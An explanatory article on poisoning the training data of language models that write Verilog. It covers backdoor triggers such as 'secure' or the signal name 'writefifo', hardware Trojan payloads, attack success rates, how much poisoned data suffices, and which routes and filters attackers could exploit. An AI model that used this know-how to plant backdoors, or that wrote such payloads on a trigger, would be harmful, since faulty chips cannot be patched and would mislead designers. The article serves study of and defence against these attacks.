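# Data poisoning of language models used for hardware design

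## Language models for chip design and how their training data can be tampered with

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves, which in hardware design means producing faulty circuits. Chip designers describe digital circuits in code, usually Verilog, and since about 2023 researchers and companies have trained language models to write that code from English descriptions. Much of the training data comes from public code sites, other language models or outside suppliers, and developers check only some of its properties before using it. Someone who controls part of the data may therefore be able to train the model to write code for faulty circuits.

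Researchers have mostly studied one form of the attack, the backdoor, in which the model learns a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. The cue is called the prompt trigger, and the harmful or degraded circuit logic that the model then writes is called the payload.

### From a sentence to a chip

*VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) reproduces a short record from a public training set that pairs a specification with Verilog code. The specification is an instruction asking for a circuit with four one-bit inputs, a, b, c and d, that outputs 1 when "the input" is a multiple of 3 and 0 otherwise. The code is written at the register-transfer level (RTL). RTL code describes a circuit as registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, and the logic between them, though this circuit needs no registers. The code adds the four bits and sets the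 output to 1 if the sum is divisible by 3.

An engineer would now simulate the code using a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs. A testbench can try all sixteen input combinations here, which is not feasible for a large design. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary criterion that a design is correct if it passes every check in its testbench. Whether this design passes depends on how whoever wrote the testbench read the instruction, which leaves open whether "the input" is the sum of the four bits or the four-bit number they form. For example, 1100 is the number 12, a multiple of 3, but its bits sum to 2. The two readings give different outputs for nine of the sixteen inputs. Rajabi and colleagues had a second language model rebuild the circuit from the instruction, with the exact list of inputs and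 outputs added. All five attempts used the reading that the original code does not.

The next step is synthesis, in which a tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and maps the gates to cells that a factory can make. With the open-source synthesiser Yosys and a 45-nanometre cell library, the example becomes five cells with an area of 5.9 square micrometres and a longest delay of 0.11 nanoseconds. Another tool turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric plan of the chip. According to *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, 2024), the design company usually owns no factory and sends the layout to outside firms for fabrication, testing and packaging.

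Once a chip is manufactured, its logic is fixed. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (Santana, Gyaase and Zheng, 2026) describes flaws in silicon as difficult or impossible to patch, unlike flaws in software. Yang and colleagues note that remaking the chip often costs millions of dollars, and this may not be an option for systems already in the field.

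Hardware Trojans were a concern before language models were used to write circuits. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious modification of a circuit that typically lies dormant until certain signal values, called its activation condition, occur inside the chip. Wang, Alrahis and colleagues describe an attacker in the foundry or at a third-party design house. A poisoned language model would instead insert the Trojan at the start of the design flow, before the company has a trusted design to compare against. The activation condition is separate from the prompt trigger, which is part of an engineer's request and takes effect once, when the model writes the code. The activation condition depends on signals in the circuit and may first occur years after the chip has shipped.

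### How a model learns to write RTL, and how developers grade it

Few developers train a hardware model from nothing, though Fu, Li and colleagues, in *Hardware Phi-1.5B*, did start from random weights. The usual way is to take a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights, and fine-tune it: train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, here pairs of a specification x and RTL code y. Training lowers the loss

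L = −Σ log P(y|x)

where the sum runs over the pairs and P(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded code, given the specification. A model writes code piece by piece, in tokens that are often shorter than a word, so P(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y, each one given the specification and the tokens before it. If the model gives a recorded answer a probability of 0.01, that pair adds 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 it adds 0.7. Each step of training shifts the weights so that the recorded answers become likelier.

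That formula has no term for whether y is a correct or safe circuit. Training on a pair makes its code more likely, whether or not the code contains a payload. If the payload always appears together with some unusual phrase in x, the model can lower its loss by learning a backdoor, which makes the payload likely after that phrase and unlikely elsewhere.

In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a fairly typical recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a general coding model with seven billion weights, on 87,000 examples six times over, which took about 78 hours on eight A100 processors. (A method that takes less computing trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original ones fixed.) They then added a stage of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program simulates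 each answer on random inputs alongside a golden reference, a trusted design for the same task. An answer with the right format earns a reward of 1 if its outputs match the reference throughout, and 0 if they do not. This stage does reward correctness, but only as agreement with the reference on the inputs the program tried.

To grade a finished model, developers let it write n designs for each test problem and count the number c that pass the testbench. The standard score is

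pass@k = the average over problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k designs picked at random all fail. Pass@1 is therefore the estimated probability that a single generated design passes its tests. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *RTL-Breaker*, use n = 10 and k = 1. On a problem where 3 of the 10 designs pass, the model scores 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. With k = 5 the very same designs would score 0.92, so it matters which k a developer quotes.

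The problems most often come from VerilogEval, a benchmark that draws on the exercise site HDLBits, as *LLM4RTL* (2026) notes. Its second version has 156 problems in each of two formats. Scores are now high. CodeV-R1 reached about 69% pass@1 in 2025, and *Survey and Benchmarking of Large Language Models for RTL Code Generation* (2025) measured up to 89.74% for general commercial models with no hardware fine-tuning. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-RTL*, consider VerilogEval saturated and prefer CVDP, which has much longer specifications and includes editing and debugging tasks. Scores on CVDP are lower. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-Interact*, report 48.7% pass@1 on 302 CVDP problems for their own 32-billion-parameter model, against 51.5% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with access to design tools. Newer versions of both general models have since been released.

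Benchmark scores rarely reveal a backdoor, because few test problems will contain the trigger. Researchers who study attacks therefore also report the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the model writes the payload when given a test prompt meant to trigger it. An attacker wants an ASR close to 100% and the same pass@1 the model would have had without poisoning. Yang and colleagues reproduced three attacks on models fine-tuned for Verilog and found an average ASR of 89% with no defence in place.

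### Where the training data comes from

Public Verilog is scarce because companies guard RTL as intellectual property, and the code they do publish seldom comes with an English description that could serve as a specification. *RTLCurator* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that public Verilog resources are more than a hundred times scarcer than those for general-purpose programming languages. Work on hardware models has largely consisted of finding ways around this shortage.

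The early models of 2023 and 2024 were trained on different kinds of data. VeriGen was fine-tuned on raw code, 400 megabytes of Verilog from GitHub and textbooks. RTLCoder was trained on about 27,000 instruction–code pairs, with both the instructions and the code written by GPT-3.5. OriGen's training data began as existing code, which a language model augmented using compiler errors as feedback. NVIDIA trained ChipNeMo on public datasets and the company's internal design files. Later models have overtaken all four, but RTLCoder's data in particular is still in use. Rajabi and colleagues built their 2026 dataset on it, and Yang and colleagues used it to train a component of their defence against backdoors.

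Newer pipelines combine the two older methods by scraping code and having a strong language model write new examples from it. For CodeV-R1, Zhu and colleagues collected roughly 150,000 Verilog snippets from GitHub, had DeepSeek-V3 describe each one in English, and had DeepSeek-R1 write new code from the description, together with its reasoning. Deng and colleagues at NVIDIA gathered about five million RTL scripts from public repositories, cut them down to 157,000 seed designs, and used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to expand these into 1.7 million training examples. In some examples the task is to write a design from a specification, and in others it is to extend a simplified design or repair a broken one. *InCoder-32B* (2026), a model for several kinds of industrial code, draws on public repositories, web data and scanned technical literature.

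Other developers reuse these collections. Shi and colleagues trained RTL-Interact on the published CodeV-R1 dataset plus 13,480 worked examples that a newer DeepSeek model produced from it. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) applies the CodeV-R1 collection procedure to about 150,000 GitHub snippets for a model that turns circuit diagrams into Verilog. *ChipMATE* (2026) uses existing public datasets for its Verilog-writing component. SiliconMind-7B, the model described in *EvolVE* (2026), also uses public datasets, which DeepSeek-R1 first filtered and expanded. The data has also been used outside specialised hardware models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a general reasoning model, lists the ACE-RTL data among its training material, about 1.2 million examples after further filtering. A tampered file in an early dataset could therefore reach models whose developers never saw it,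 although each later rewrite or filter could remove the poison.

### Ways in

Mankali and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both put poisoned examples directly into the fine-tuning set, so their results cover only what happens once the training data has been poisoned. How easily poisoned examples could get into the set differs by route, and judging this requires a close reading of the data pipelines.

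Public repositories are the most open route, since anyone can upload Verilog to GitHub. Collectors filter the code they find, but only for usability. Deng and colleagues removed duplicates, machine-generated netlists and modules of extreme length, checked the syntax, and dropped designs that resembled benchmark problems. A tidy module with a few extra lines of harmful logic passes all of these filters. Deduplication would hinder an attacker most, because it removes the near-copies that would otherwise raise the poisoning rate, the share of poisoned examples in the training set.

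What happens to a planted module next depends on the pipeline. ACE-RTL uses the scraped seeds as the correct answers in its editing and debugging tasks, so planted logic could enter training as the target. In CodeV-R1's fine-tuning stage, the model that writes the training code sees only an English summary of the scraped code, so a payload that the summary omits is lost. The reinforcement-learning stage does use the original snippet as the golden reference, but only if DeepSeek-R1's version matched it in simulation. A payload that random inputs never trigger would pass that comparison, but for the same reason it would seldom affect the reward, so this looks like a poor way to teach a backdoor.

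Developers who use a published dataset don't have to collect their own examples, and many will trust the checks already made on it. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRTLSet*, released 131,000 modules on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. Of these, 102,000 came from Verilog on GitHub, and the rest were translated from C, C++ and VHDL, another hardware language. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the descriptions. Such a dataset is useful because others can download it and begin training, but an attacker could also publish one of their own or circulate an altered copy. Users who want a quick check tend to ask a language model to grade the examples, as Shi and colleagues did with the CodeV-R1 pairs before building on them, but these grades can miss basic faults. PyraNet, a public collection of some 690,000 designs, includes a language model's quality ratings, and Rajabi and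 colleagues found almost no relation between those ratings and whether a design synthesises (a rank correlation of 0.08). According to Fu and Guo, in *Constructing Secure Hardware Dataset to Support the Application of Large Language Models*, filters that look for suspicious text do no better in this field, because the danger in a hardware design usually comes from its behaviour rather than its wording.

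Poisoned data can also come from the model that generates synthetic examples. If that model has a backdoor, or copies a payload from its seed material, the fault appears in new code with no link to a suspicious uploader. Some of the checks on generated examples are circular. In RTL-Interact's specification-to-design tasks, the teacher model writes both the circuit and the testbench, and Shi and colleagues keep the example if the circuit passes that testbench and synthesises. A compromised teacher could write a testbench that never triggers its own payload. Their other tasks are safer because the finished design must match an existing reference in simulation. *iCoder-27B* (2026) also trains on teacher-written RTL examples, 18,256 of them, which it describes as verified. How much protection this gives depends on what the verifier compares them with.

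In-house archives are harder for attackers to reach. ChipNeMo was trained on one, and Wang, Alrahis and colleagues list another example, a debugging model trained on 92,143 samples of Huawei's hardware code. Mankali and colleagues include manipulating in-house datasets among an attacker's options. The attacker would have to be an employee, an intruder, or perhaps a supplier, since companies buy reusable design blocks that end up in the same archive. Such an archive is useful to an attacker because its code resembles what the company's engineers will later ask the model to write.

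The last route needs no access to anyone's training data. Nearly all the models above start from another organisation's checkpoint. For example, CodeV-R1 starts from Qwen2.5-Coder and *iCoder-27B* from Qwen3.6-27B. Companies can also download or rent a finished hardware model. Any poisoning is then already in the weights, and the customer has no dataset to inspect. Provenance controls, which record where a model came from and who changed it, can partly make up for this, but they don't show that the original supplier was honest.

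### Two attackers

There are two kinds of possible attacker, and the weaker one controls only data. Mankali and colleagues assume that this attacker can alter part of the training set but cannot influence the training itself. Yang and colleagues assume the same, give 1% to 5% as the typical poisoning rate, and rule out any influence on how the victim later runs the model. The attacker does not know which checkpoint the developer will start from or which examples the filters will discard. They also have to guess how engineers will word their requests, and they cannot test the backdoor before the model is in use.

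The stronger attacker supplies the finished model and faces none of those limits. This attacker can choose the poisoning rate, measure the ASR and pass@1 after each attempt, and publish only when both look right. They can also alter the weights directly, without using poisoned examples. Researchers who poison their own model fall between the two cases. They might change only the data, but they can see all of it and know that none of it will be removed before training. An ASR from such an experiment is best treated as an optimistic estimate of what an attacker could achieve by uploading files to GitHub.

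So far, the research literature documents poisoning of hardware-design models only in experiments, with no known case of an outsider poisoning a model that engineers were using. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, gives RTL-Breaker, the laboratory framework of Mankali and colleagues, as its example of training-data poisoning and adds that work on defences lags behind work on attacks. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies have little reason to publish their internal models' output, and finding a Trojan in generated RTL would not establish whether it came from the training data.

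### Backdoors, general damage and ordinary bugs

A backdoor is a targeted attack that does not affect a model's responses to ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues formally define a backdoored model as one that returns a sound design when the specification lacks the trigger and a malicious one when the trigger is present. In general corruption, by contrast, someone feeds a model enough bad examples to make it worse overall. This lowers pass@1, so a developer who runs VerilogEval before release has a fair chance of noticing it.

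Accidental defects are harder to tell apart from poisoning because public Verilog contains so many of them. Rajabi and colleagues removed designs that resembled benchmarks from two large datasets, RTLCoder and PyraNet, and tried to synthesise the rest. Synthesis failed for 28% of the RTLCoder designs and 43% of the PyraNet designs. Of those that did synthesise, 16% in RTLCoder and 19% in PyraNet produced no logic gates. Some of these empty circuits are harmless, such as modules that only rearrange wires, but others are wrong. For example, an RTLCoder module named and_gate always outputs 1 because of a logic error. Another record pairs a request for the AND of four inputs with code for a NOR, which is 1 only when all four inputs are 0, and the pair would look the same if an attacker had written it.

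The share of pairs in which the code correctly implements the instruction is less certain. Cai and colleagues cite an audit of 1,000 sampled examples in which only 24.4% of RTLCoder pairs and 53.5% of OriGen pairs passed automatically generated tests. Yang and colleagues followed the method of the group behind that audit, filtering RTLCoder with tests written by GPT-4o, and about 12,000 of the 27,000 pairs passed. That is 44%, a higher share but still less than half of a standard training set. Generated tests are evidently imprecise, and some of the pairs that fail them are probably correct.

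Models trained on such material write insecure hardware code even when no attacker is involved. On the Verilog tasks in *HardSecBench* (2026), which tests for known classes of hardware weakness, the models' code passed the security checks 44.93% of the time. Cai and colleagues found that discarding the pairs that failed verification produced no better a model than selecting pairs by an automatic score, which itself did worse than random selection. Models can still learn syntax and interface conventions from faulty examples, and strict filtering leaves mostly short, simple modules. Defective pairs therefore tend to stay in the training data, and at these rates, a reviewer who finds a pair whose code contradicts its instruction has most likely found a mistake rather than deliberate tampering.

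## How a phrase in a prompt is tied to a faulty circuit

An attacker plants a backdoor by pairing one cue in the training requests with one kind of fault in the code, so the model can learn to write that fault when the cue appears. Accidental faults are not tied to the wording of requests, so a model cannot learn from a request when to write them.

### Learning the condition

Suppose a training set contains 100 requests for a memory module. In 95 of them the code is sound. In the other five the request includes the word "secure" and the code includes a payload. For simplicity, assume that the model can write only two versions of the module, one with the payload and one without. If the word has no effect on the model's output, the lowest loss comes from giving the payload version a probability of 0.05 every time:

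−95 ln 0.95 − 5 ln 0.05 ≈ 19.9

If the model instead gives the payload a probability near 1 after "secure" and near 0 otherwise, the loss on these examples falls almost to zero, so training favours this conditional rule.

If the five requests also differ from the rest in some other way, such as a repeated phrase, the model could learn to respond to that difference instead of the cue. Mankali and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to reword the requests and vary both the clean and the malicious code, which leaves the cue as the main thing the poisoned examples have in common.

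The attack needs clean examples as well as poisoned ones, because without them the model could lower its loss just as well by writing the payload into every memory module. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed this with software in *You Autocomplete Me*. They wanted a code-completion model to suggest ECB, an insecure encryption mode, but only to people working on one chosen project. Their "bad" examples contained text typical of that project and used ECB, while their "good" examples lacked the text and used a secure mode. A third set used other settings from the same library, to keep the model accurate on those. In one test on a GPT-2 model, the probability that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 73% inside the chosen project, and the model almost never put ECB first elsewhere. An untargeted version, which left out the good examples, raised that probability from 0% to 100% in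 every project.

### A cue that is rare but believable

A common word makes a weak trigger. In the memory example, suppose that five clean requests contain "secure", as the five poisoned ones do. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the payload a probability of 5/10 after that word, so it writes the payload only half the time. With twenty such clean requests, the probability would be 5/25, or a fifth. A common word would also trigger the payload for people the attacker did not target, including testers who might find it.

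Mankali and colleagues therefore counted the words in VeriGen's training corpus and found "robust" and "secure" among the ten rarest keywords. They point out that this is convenient for an attacker, because an engineer who types one of these words probably wants the kind of circuit that is worth sabotaging.

An invented string would be even rarer. Yang and colleagues tested one using BadPre, a method from research on ordinary text. BadPre inserts the meaningless token "cf" into the prompt three times. Without a defence, their three models wrote the payload for 88% to 94% of the triggered VerilogEval prompts. But engineers don't type "cf" into a specification, and an attacker who has only poisoned the training data can't add it to the prompts. Schuster and colleagues likewise point out that an attacker targeting software has to find triggers that already occur in the victim's work.

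*Poison with Style*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes the objection further. It argues that earlier attacks unrealistically relied on an outsider sneaking trigger words into a developer's prompts, or on the developer happening to use them. Its own trigger is the formatting style of the surrounding code, which editor plugins apply automatically. The poisoned models, which were built to write software, wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time. The attack could plausibly transfer to a Verilog model that extends or repairs existing modules, since that model also receives formatted code, but it would not work on a model that receives only English descriptions.

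Words similar to the trigger in the poisoned examples can also set off the backdoor. Yang and colleagues trained models on the cue "security" and then had GPT-5 paraphrase the prompts, which sometimes changed the word to "secure" or "safe". On ResBench, a set of 56 more realistic design problems, Qwen2.5-Coder still wrote the payload for 61% of the paraphrased prompts, DeepSeek-Coder for 32% and CodeLlama for 14%. This makes the intended engineer more likely to set off the backdoor, but a count of the exact word, like the one for VeriGen, underestimates how often the backdoor will go off by accident.

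### The five case studies in RTL-Breaker

In November 2024, Mankali and colleagues released RTL-Breaker, the first backdoor attack on models that write hardware code. They presented it in 2025 at DATE, a European conference on design automation. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a general model from Meta, on Verilog from VeriGen's corpus, after dropping files with syntax errors and removing irrelevant comments. They used a modest server with a 32-gigabyte V100 processor. For each kind of circuit, they mixed 4 or 5 poisoned samples with 95 clean ones. They ran five case studies of ten designs each, with the cue in a different place each time.

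In one experiment, the trigger was the word "arithmetic" in a request for a four-bit adder. Adding two binary numbers can produce a carry from each column to the next, as in decimal addition. The clean model wrote a carry-lookahead adder, which works out the carries directly from the inputs. The poisoned model wrote a ripple-carry adder, in which each column needs the carry from the one before. The ripple-carry adder is slower, and the gap grows with the number of bits. Correct adders of both kinds give the same sums, so a test that only compares outputs cannot distinguish them.

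This example is rather weak evidence of a backdoor. Ripple-carry is the simplest way to build an adder, so an unpoisoned model would presumably write one quite often. Mankali and colleagues do not report how often their clean model did so when the request said "arithmetic". The clean adder is also wrong as printed. It lines the carries up with the wrong columns, so it gives 4 as the sum of 1 and 1.

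The comment-based attack targeted a priority encoder, a circuit that reports which of several active inputs has the highest priority. A comment in the training code contained the words "simple" and "secure". When a later prompt used those words, the model wrote a similar harmless-looking comment, along with logic that changed the encoder's output for one input pattern. A developer could strip all comments from the training data to remove such cues, but Mankali and colleagues found that this cut pass@1 by a factor of 1.62.

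The module-name attack paired the word "robust" with a round-robin arbiter, a circuit that shares a memory or communication bus among several users by granting access in turn. When three particular users out of the four request access at once, the payload always grants it to the same one. If those requests persist, the other two never get access. The user that gets access did request it, so a check for unrequested grants would not detect the fault.

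For the signal-name attack, the prompt asked for a first-in, first-out buffer (FIFO), a queue that holds data until another part of the chip is ready for it, and specified the name "writefifo" for the signal that enables writing. When the incoming byte has one particular value, the payload skips the write but still advances the write position. That byte is lost, and the queue later delivers whatever the skipped slot held before.

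In the last case study, the trigger was a code structure that uses the Verilog keyword "negedge", which makes logic respond when a signal, often the clock, falls from 1 to 0. When the prompt for a memory module involved this keyword, the model added logic that returned a fixed wrong value for reads from one address, while reads from all other addresses were correct. The paper's opening example uses the same payload with "secure" as the trigger, so one payload can evidently be paired with quite different triggers.

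Mankali and colleagues ran VerilogEval on the backdoored models and reported pass@1 at 0.97 times the clean model's score in the arbiter case and 0.95 times in the FIFO case. They concluded that VerilogEval could not detect the payloads. Few benchmark prompts are likely to contain a trigger, so the ratios show only that the backdoored models handled ordinary requests nearly as well as the clean model. They don't show whether a testbench written for the triggered design would detect the payloads.

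RTL-Breaker's main weakness is that it reports no activation rate, the share of triggered prompts that produced the malicious logic. Mankali and colleagues say the backdoored model writes this logic "systematically and reliably", but they give only examples. They also don't say how often the payload appeared without the trigger.

### Later measurements

*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, May 2026), a review by three of the researchers behind RTL-Breaker, still gave RTL-Breaker as its only example of a backdoor attack on hardware models. The newer experiments come from work on defences, where the researchers needed a poisoned model to defend, and they do include activation rates.

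Yang and colleagues used RTL-Breaker's approach with the word "security" as the trigger, as in a request for a "security Verilog module", and poisoned 5% of the training examples. On VerilogEval, the attack success rate (ASR) was 82% for DeepSeek-Coder, 89% for CodeLlama and 94% for Qwen2.5-Coder, each with about seven billion weights. These rates are better evidence than the printed examples that a single believable word can serve as a trigger. But the payload was the same two lines of code for every circuit, which a model can learn by copying. RTL-Breaker's payloads had to fit the logic of a particular arbiter or buffer, so the measured rates may not apply to them.

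*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic payloads. The researchers took 70 Trojans from the public Trust-Hub collection and recent studies. These covered five kinds of design: two encryption circuits (AES and RSA), a serial port (UART), a memory (SRAM) and a small microcontroller (PIC). They used ChatGPT to expand the Trojans into 2,500 samples and added some of these to the fine-tuning data. The ASR on 125 test prompts was 94% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 96% for CodeLlama-13B. So models of this size can learn more elaborate payloads too, at least for kinds of circuit that appear in the poisoned data.

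### What the payloads do

*RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) sorts payloads into four classes by their effect on the circuit: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and reduced performance. Most of RTL-Breaker's payloads change the circuit's function. The memory returns a wrong value, the buffer loses a byte and the encoder gives a wrong output. The slow adder falls under reduced performance. The arbiter could count as denial of service, because it shuts out some users, or as reduced performance, because Mankali and colleagues describe the effect as unfair allocation that may degrade performance.

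None of the five leaks information. The clearest example of a payload that does is the one Yang and colleagues call a covert register. It adds an internal variable that copies one of the module's inputs, and an instruction to the synthesis tool not to remove that variable. The variable is not connected to any output, so the circuit behaves exactly as specified and passes every check in its testbench. The copy is always present, so the payload has no activation condition.

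Yang and colleagues say that this payload allows leakage through a side channel, a physical effect such as power consumption that an outsider can measure. The threat looks modest as the code stands. A variable declared as a register in Verilog does not have to become a storage element, and this one only follows the input, so it keeps no record of past values. It also sends nothing off the chip. An attacker would have to detect the small extra electrical activity from one more copy of a signal already in the circuit. Yang and colleagues counted how often the models wrote the extra lines, but did not measure whether anyone could recover data from the finished circuit. The payload is best seen as a convenient test of whether a model has learned a backdoor, and as proof that a circuit can contain unrequested logic while all its outputs are correct.

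RTLGuard covers all four classes in one experiment. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali had a language model write Trojans of each class, then fine-tuned four models on them. On 100 held-out prompts, the ASR ranged from 68% for CodeV-R1 to 94% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Most of the successful attacks were of the changed-function class, even though the training data contained equal numbers of Trojans from each class.

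That imbalance should be treated with caution. Poisoned samples made up 8,000 of the 10,000 training examples, far more than an outside attacker could expect to supply, and the models' pass@1 on VerilogEval fell by 13 to 28 percentage points. Another language model decided which outputs contained Trojans. With so many ordinary designs coming out wrong, it could easily have labeled mistakes as malicious changes of function. The researchers checked labels by hand and agreed with more than 90% of them, but those outputs came from a model they had already repaired. They also do not report an ASR for prompts without a trigger. A model trained mainly on Trojans may write them regardless of the prompt, in which case it would be generally corrupted rather than backdoored.

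### What software attacks had already shown

Researchers had developed several attacks on software models before anyone tried hardware. Schuster and colleagues put insecure code directly into the training files, where static analysis tools, which scan code for known bad patterns, can find it. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, moved the poison into documentation strings, which these tools usually skip. In their most disguised version, the most suspicious word of the payload never appears in the poisoned data. The examples teach the model to copy a word from the trigger text into the code, using a different random word each time, and the model later copies the missing word from the developer's own prompt. With 0.2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, a small model gave at least one insecure answer in ten tries for about 20% of relevant prompts, compared with 42% when the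 insecure code was undisguised. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, objected that developers can delete comments before training and scan what the model writes afterwards. Their attack, CodeBreaker, has GPT-4 rewrite the payload until it gets past the scanners, so that the training data and the model's output both look clean. Text filters catch little in hardware, because circuits normally contain logic that compares an address with a fixed value. An attacker therefore has less need to disguise the payload's text than its behaviour, which engineers routinely check by simulating the design and comparing it with a reference model. Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that a serious attacker would have to choose an activation condition that rarely occurs in testing, but the conditions in their own examples are not especially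 rare. If all input values are equally likely, one write in 256 activates the FIFO payload.

The most similar attack outside chip design targets models that write code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. An, Liu and colleagues designed six patterns of malicious logic for these controllers in *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*. As in hardware, the payload changes how a system behaves over time. Meanwhile, software research has moved on to models that reason before they write code, the target of the attack in *AKRASIA* (2026).

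### Do attackers prefer words that change nothing?

Yang and colleagues divide a specification into functional requirements, such as "8-bit" or "synchronous", and non-functional ones, such as "security" or "clean code". A requirement is functional if changing it would change the testbench or the circuit's expected behaviour. They hypothesise that attackers are strongly biased towards non-functional wording when choosing triggers. Their defence relies on this hypothesis, giving less weight to the non-functional part of the prompt while the model writes the code.

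The first of their three reasons is the risk of detection. If a trigger alters a functional requirement, the generated circuit may behave differently and fail its testbench. This constrains their experiments, because they insert triggers into benchmark prompts that come with fixed testbenches. It matters much less in an actual attack, where the attacker does not edit the engineer's request. An engineer who wants a memory that works on the falling clock edge will ask for one and test for that behavior. The model adds the payload to a design that does what the engineer asked, so the test fails only if it happens to activate the payload.

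Their second reason is the "rarity–frequency paradox", that a functional trigger has to be rare enough to avoid accidental activation but frequent enough in the training data for the model to learn it. However, the attacker supplies the poisoned examples and can make the cue as common in them as necessary. The word "secure" also has to meet both conditions. Non-functional language does offer more freedom, since an attacker can attach an adjective to any circuit, but an unusual signal name is also easy to attach and can be rarer than any adjective.

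Yang and colleagues also point out that attackers cannot control what engineers ask for. A trigger that needs an asynchronous reset, active-low logic and a 32-bit width in the same request might never occur. This is a good argument against elaborate combinations but a weaker one against single features, and it applies to adjectives too, as *Poison with Style* argues. An attacker targeting a particular company might even do better with a functional cue. Schuster and colleagues found that one to three textual features, such as the name of an imported module, were enough to identify most of the software projects they examined. A company's signal-naming conventions could serve the same purpose in hardware designs, although nobody appears to have tested this.

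The published triggers do not all fit the rule:

| Cue | Study | Functional by the definition above? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The meaningless token "cf" | Yang and colleagues | No |
| The sentence "Make sure the code is correct." | Yang and colleagues | No |
| The modifier "security" | Yang and colleagues | No |
| "simple" and "secure", learned from a comment | Mankali and colleagues | No |
| "arithmetic", describing an adder | Mankali and colleagues | No |
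| "robust" in a module name | Mankali and colleagues | Arguably, since a testbench refers to the module by name |
| The signal name "writefifo" | Mankali and colleagues | Yes, it is part of the interface |
| "negedge" in a memory module | Mankali and colleagues | Yes, it determines the timing |

Yang and colleagues count RTL-Breaker among the attacks that support their hypothesis, but they reproduced only the version with a quality word. Other versions use the signal name or the clock edge as the cue, and their defence is supposed to preserve both. The main gap in the case against the hypothesis is that Mankali and colleagues report no activation rates, so it is unclear whether these cues work as reliably as "security" does.

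Yang and colleagues ran poisoned models on triggered prompts and found that pass@1 did not fall. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 41.67% after clean training and between 44% and 47% after poisoning. They take this as a sign that the triggers did not change the functional requirements. But a good score was to be expected, because they had chosen both the triggers and a payload that never affects an output. The result shows that such an attack is possible, but not which triggers an attacker would choose.

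In the SafeTune experiments, Rezakhani and colleagues paraphrased the test prompts to remove wording that looked like a trigger. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, this reduced the ASR on RSA designs from 96% to 12%, but the ASR on PIC designs stayed at 80%. CodeLlama-13B showed a similar difference, with the ASR on PIC designs falling only from 100% to 72%. The researchers suggest that broader semantic patterns, rather than exact words, may activate some payloads. One such pattern could be the kind of circuit requested. A paraphrased request for a PIC microcontroller still has to ask for a PIC microcontroller, and if the training data contained few clean examples, the model could have learned to put a Trojan in all of them.

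Using a request for a particular kind of circuit as the trigger would be the hardware version of Schuster and colleagues' untargeted attack, in which the trigger was any place in a program where a developer chooses an encryption mode. Such a trigger needs no rare word, and the victim is certain to use it. But the attack is easier to discover, because anyone who tests the model on that kind of circuit will get the payload and may notice it.

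Yang and colleagues accept that functional triggers are possible and give examples, such as requests for a debug port or for special handling of one input value. They expect these to remain a minority. Functional triggers are a minority in published attacks, but researchers chose the triggers in those attacks, mostly before any defence relied on the distinction. An attacker who knows about the defence has a clear reason to use a signal name instead of an adjective.

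## How much poisoned data is needed and what it does to normal performance

To measure how much poisoned data an attack needs, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 12,000 Verilog training pairs at different poisoning rates, then inserted the trigger into every VerilogEval prompt. With 1% of the pairs poisoned (about 120), the model wrote the payload for 45.51% of the prompts, averaged over three kinds of trigger. This attack success rate (ASR) rose to 92.09% with 5% poisoned (about 600 pairs) and 97.01% with 10% poisoned (about 1,200 pairs).

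Adding more poisoned pairs soon has little effect. Assuming that an unpoisoned model never writes this payload, the first 120 pairs raised the ASR by about 38 points per hundred pairs, the next 480 by about 10 points per hundred, and the last 600 by less than 1 point per hundred. An attacker therefore gains little by going beyond 5%, and much less may be enough. If a company's engineers make five triggered requests, each with an independent 45.51% chance of producing the payload, the chance that at least one produces it is about 95%.

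These figures are for the covert register, which is the same two lines in every circuit. A payload tailored to each circuit may require more poisoned examples.

Filtering the data can raise the poisoning rate. The 12,000 pairs are those from RTLCoder's original 27,000 that passed generated tests, and working designs with the covert register added would pass them too. If an attacker had put 120 such designs into the original set, they would have made up 0.44% of the data before filtering and 1% afterwards.

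### Share or absolute number

Yang and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the share of poisoned pairs rose with their number, and the results don't show which of the two determines the ASR. This matters more as Verilog datasets grow. If the share determines it, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned pairs to reach the same ASR in a dataset ten times larger, but if the number does, the 120 pairs that gave an ASR of 45.51% would give about the same ASR in a dataset of any size.

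| Training set | Pairs | Poisoned pairs that make up 1% | Share that 120 pairs make up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTLCoder, filtered | 12,000 | 120 | 1% |
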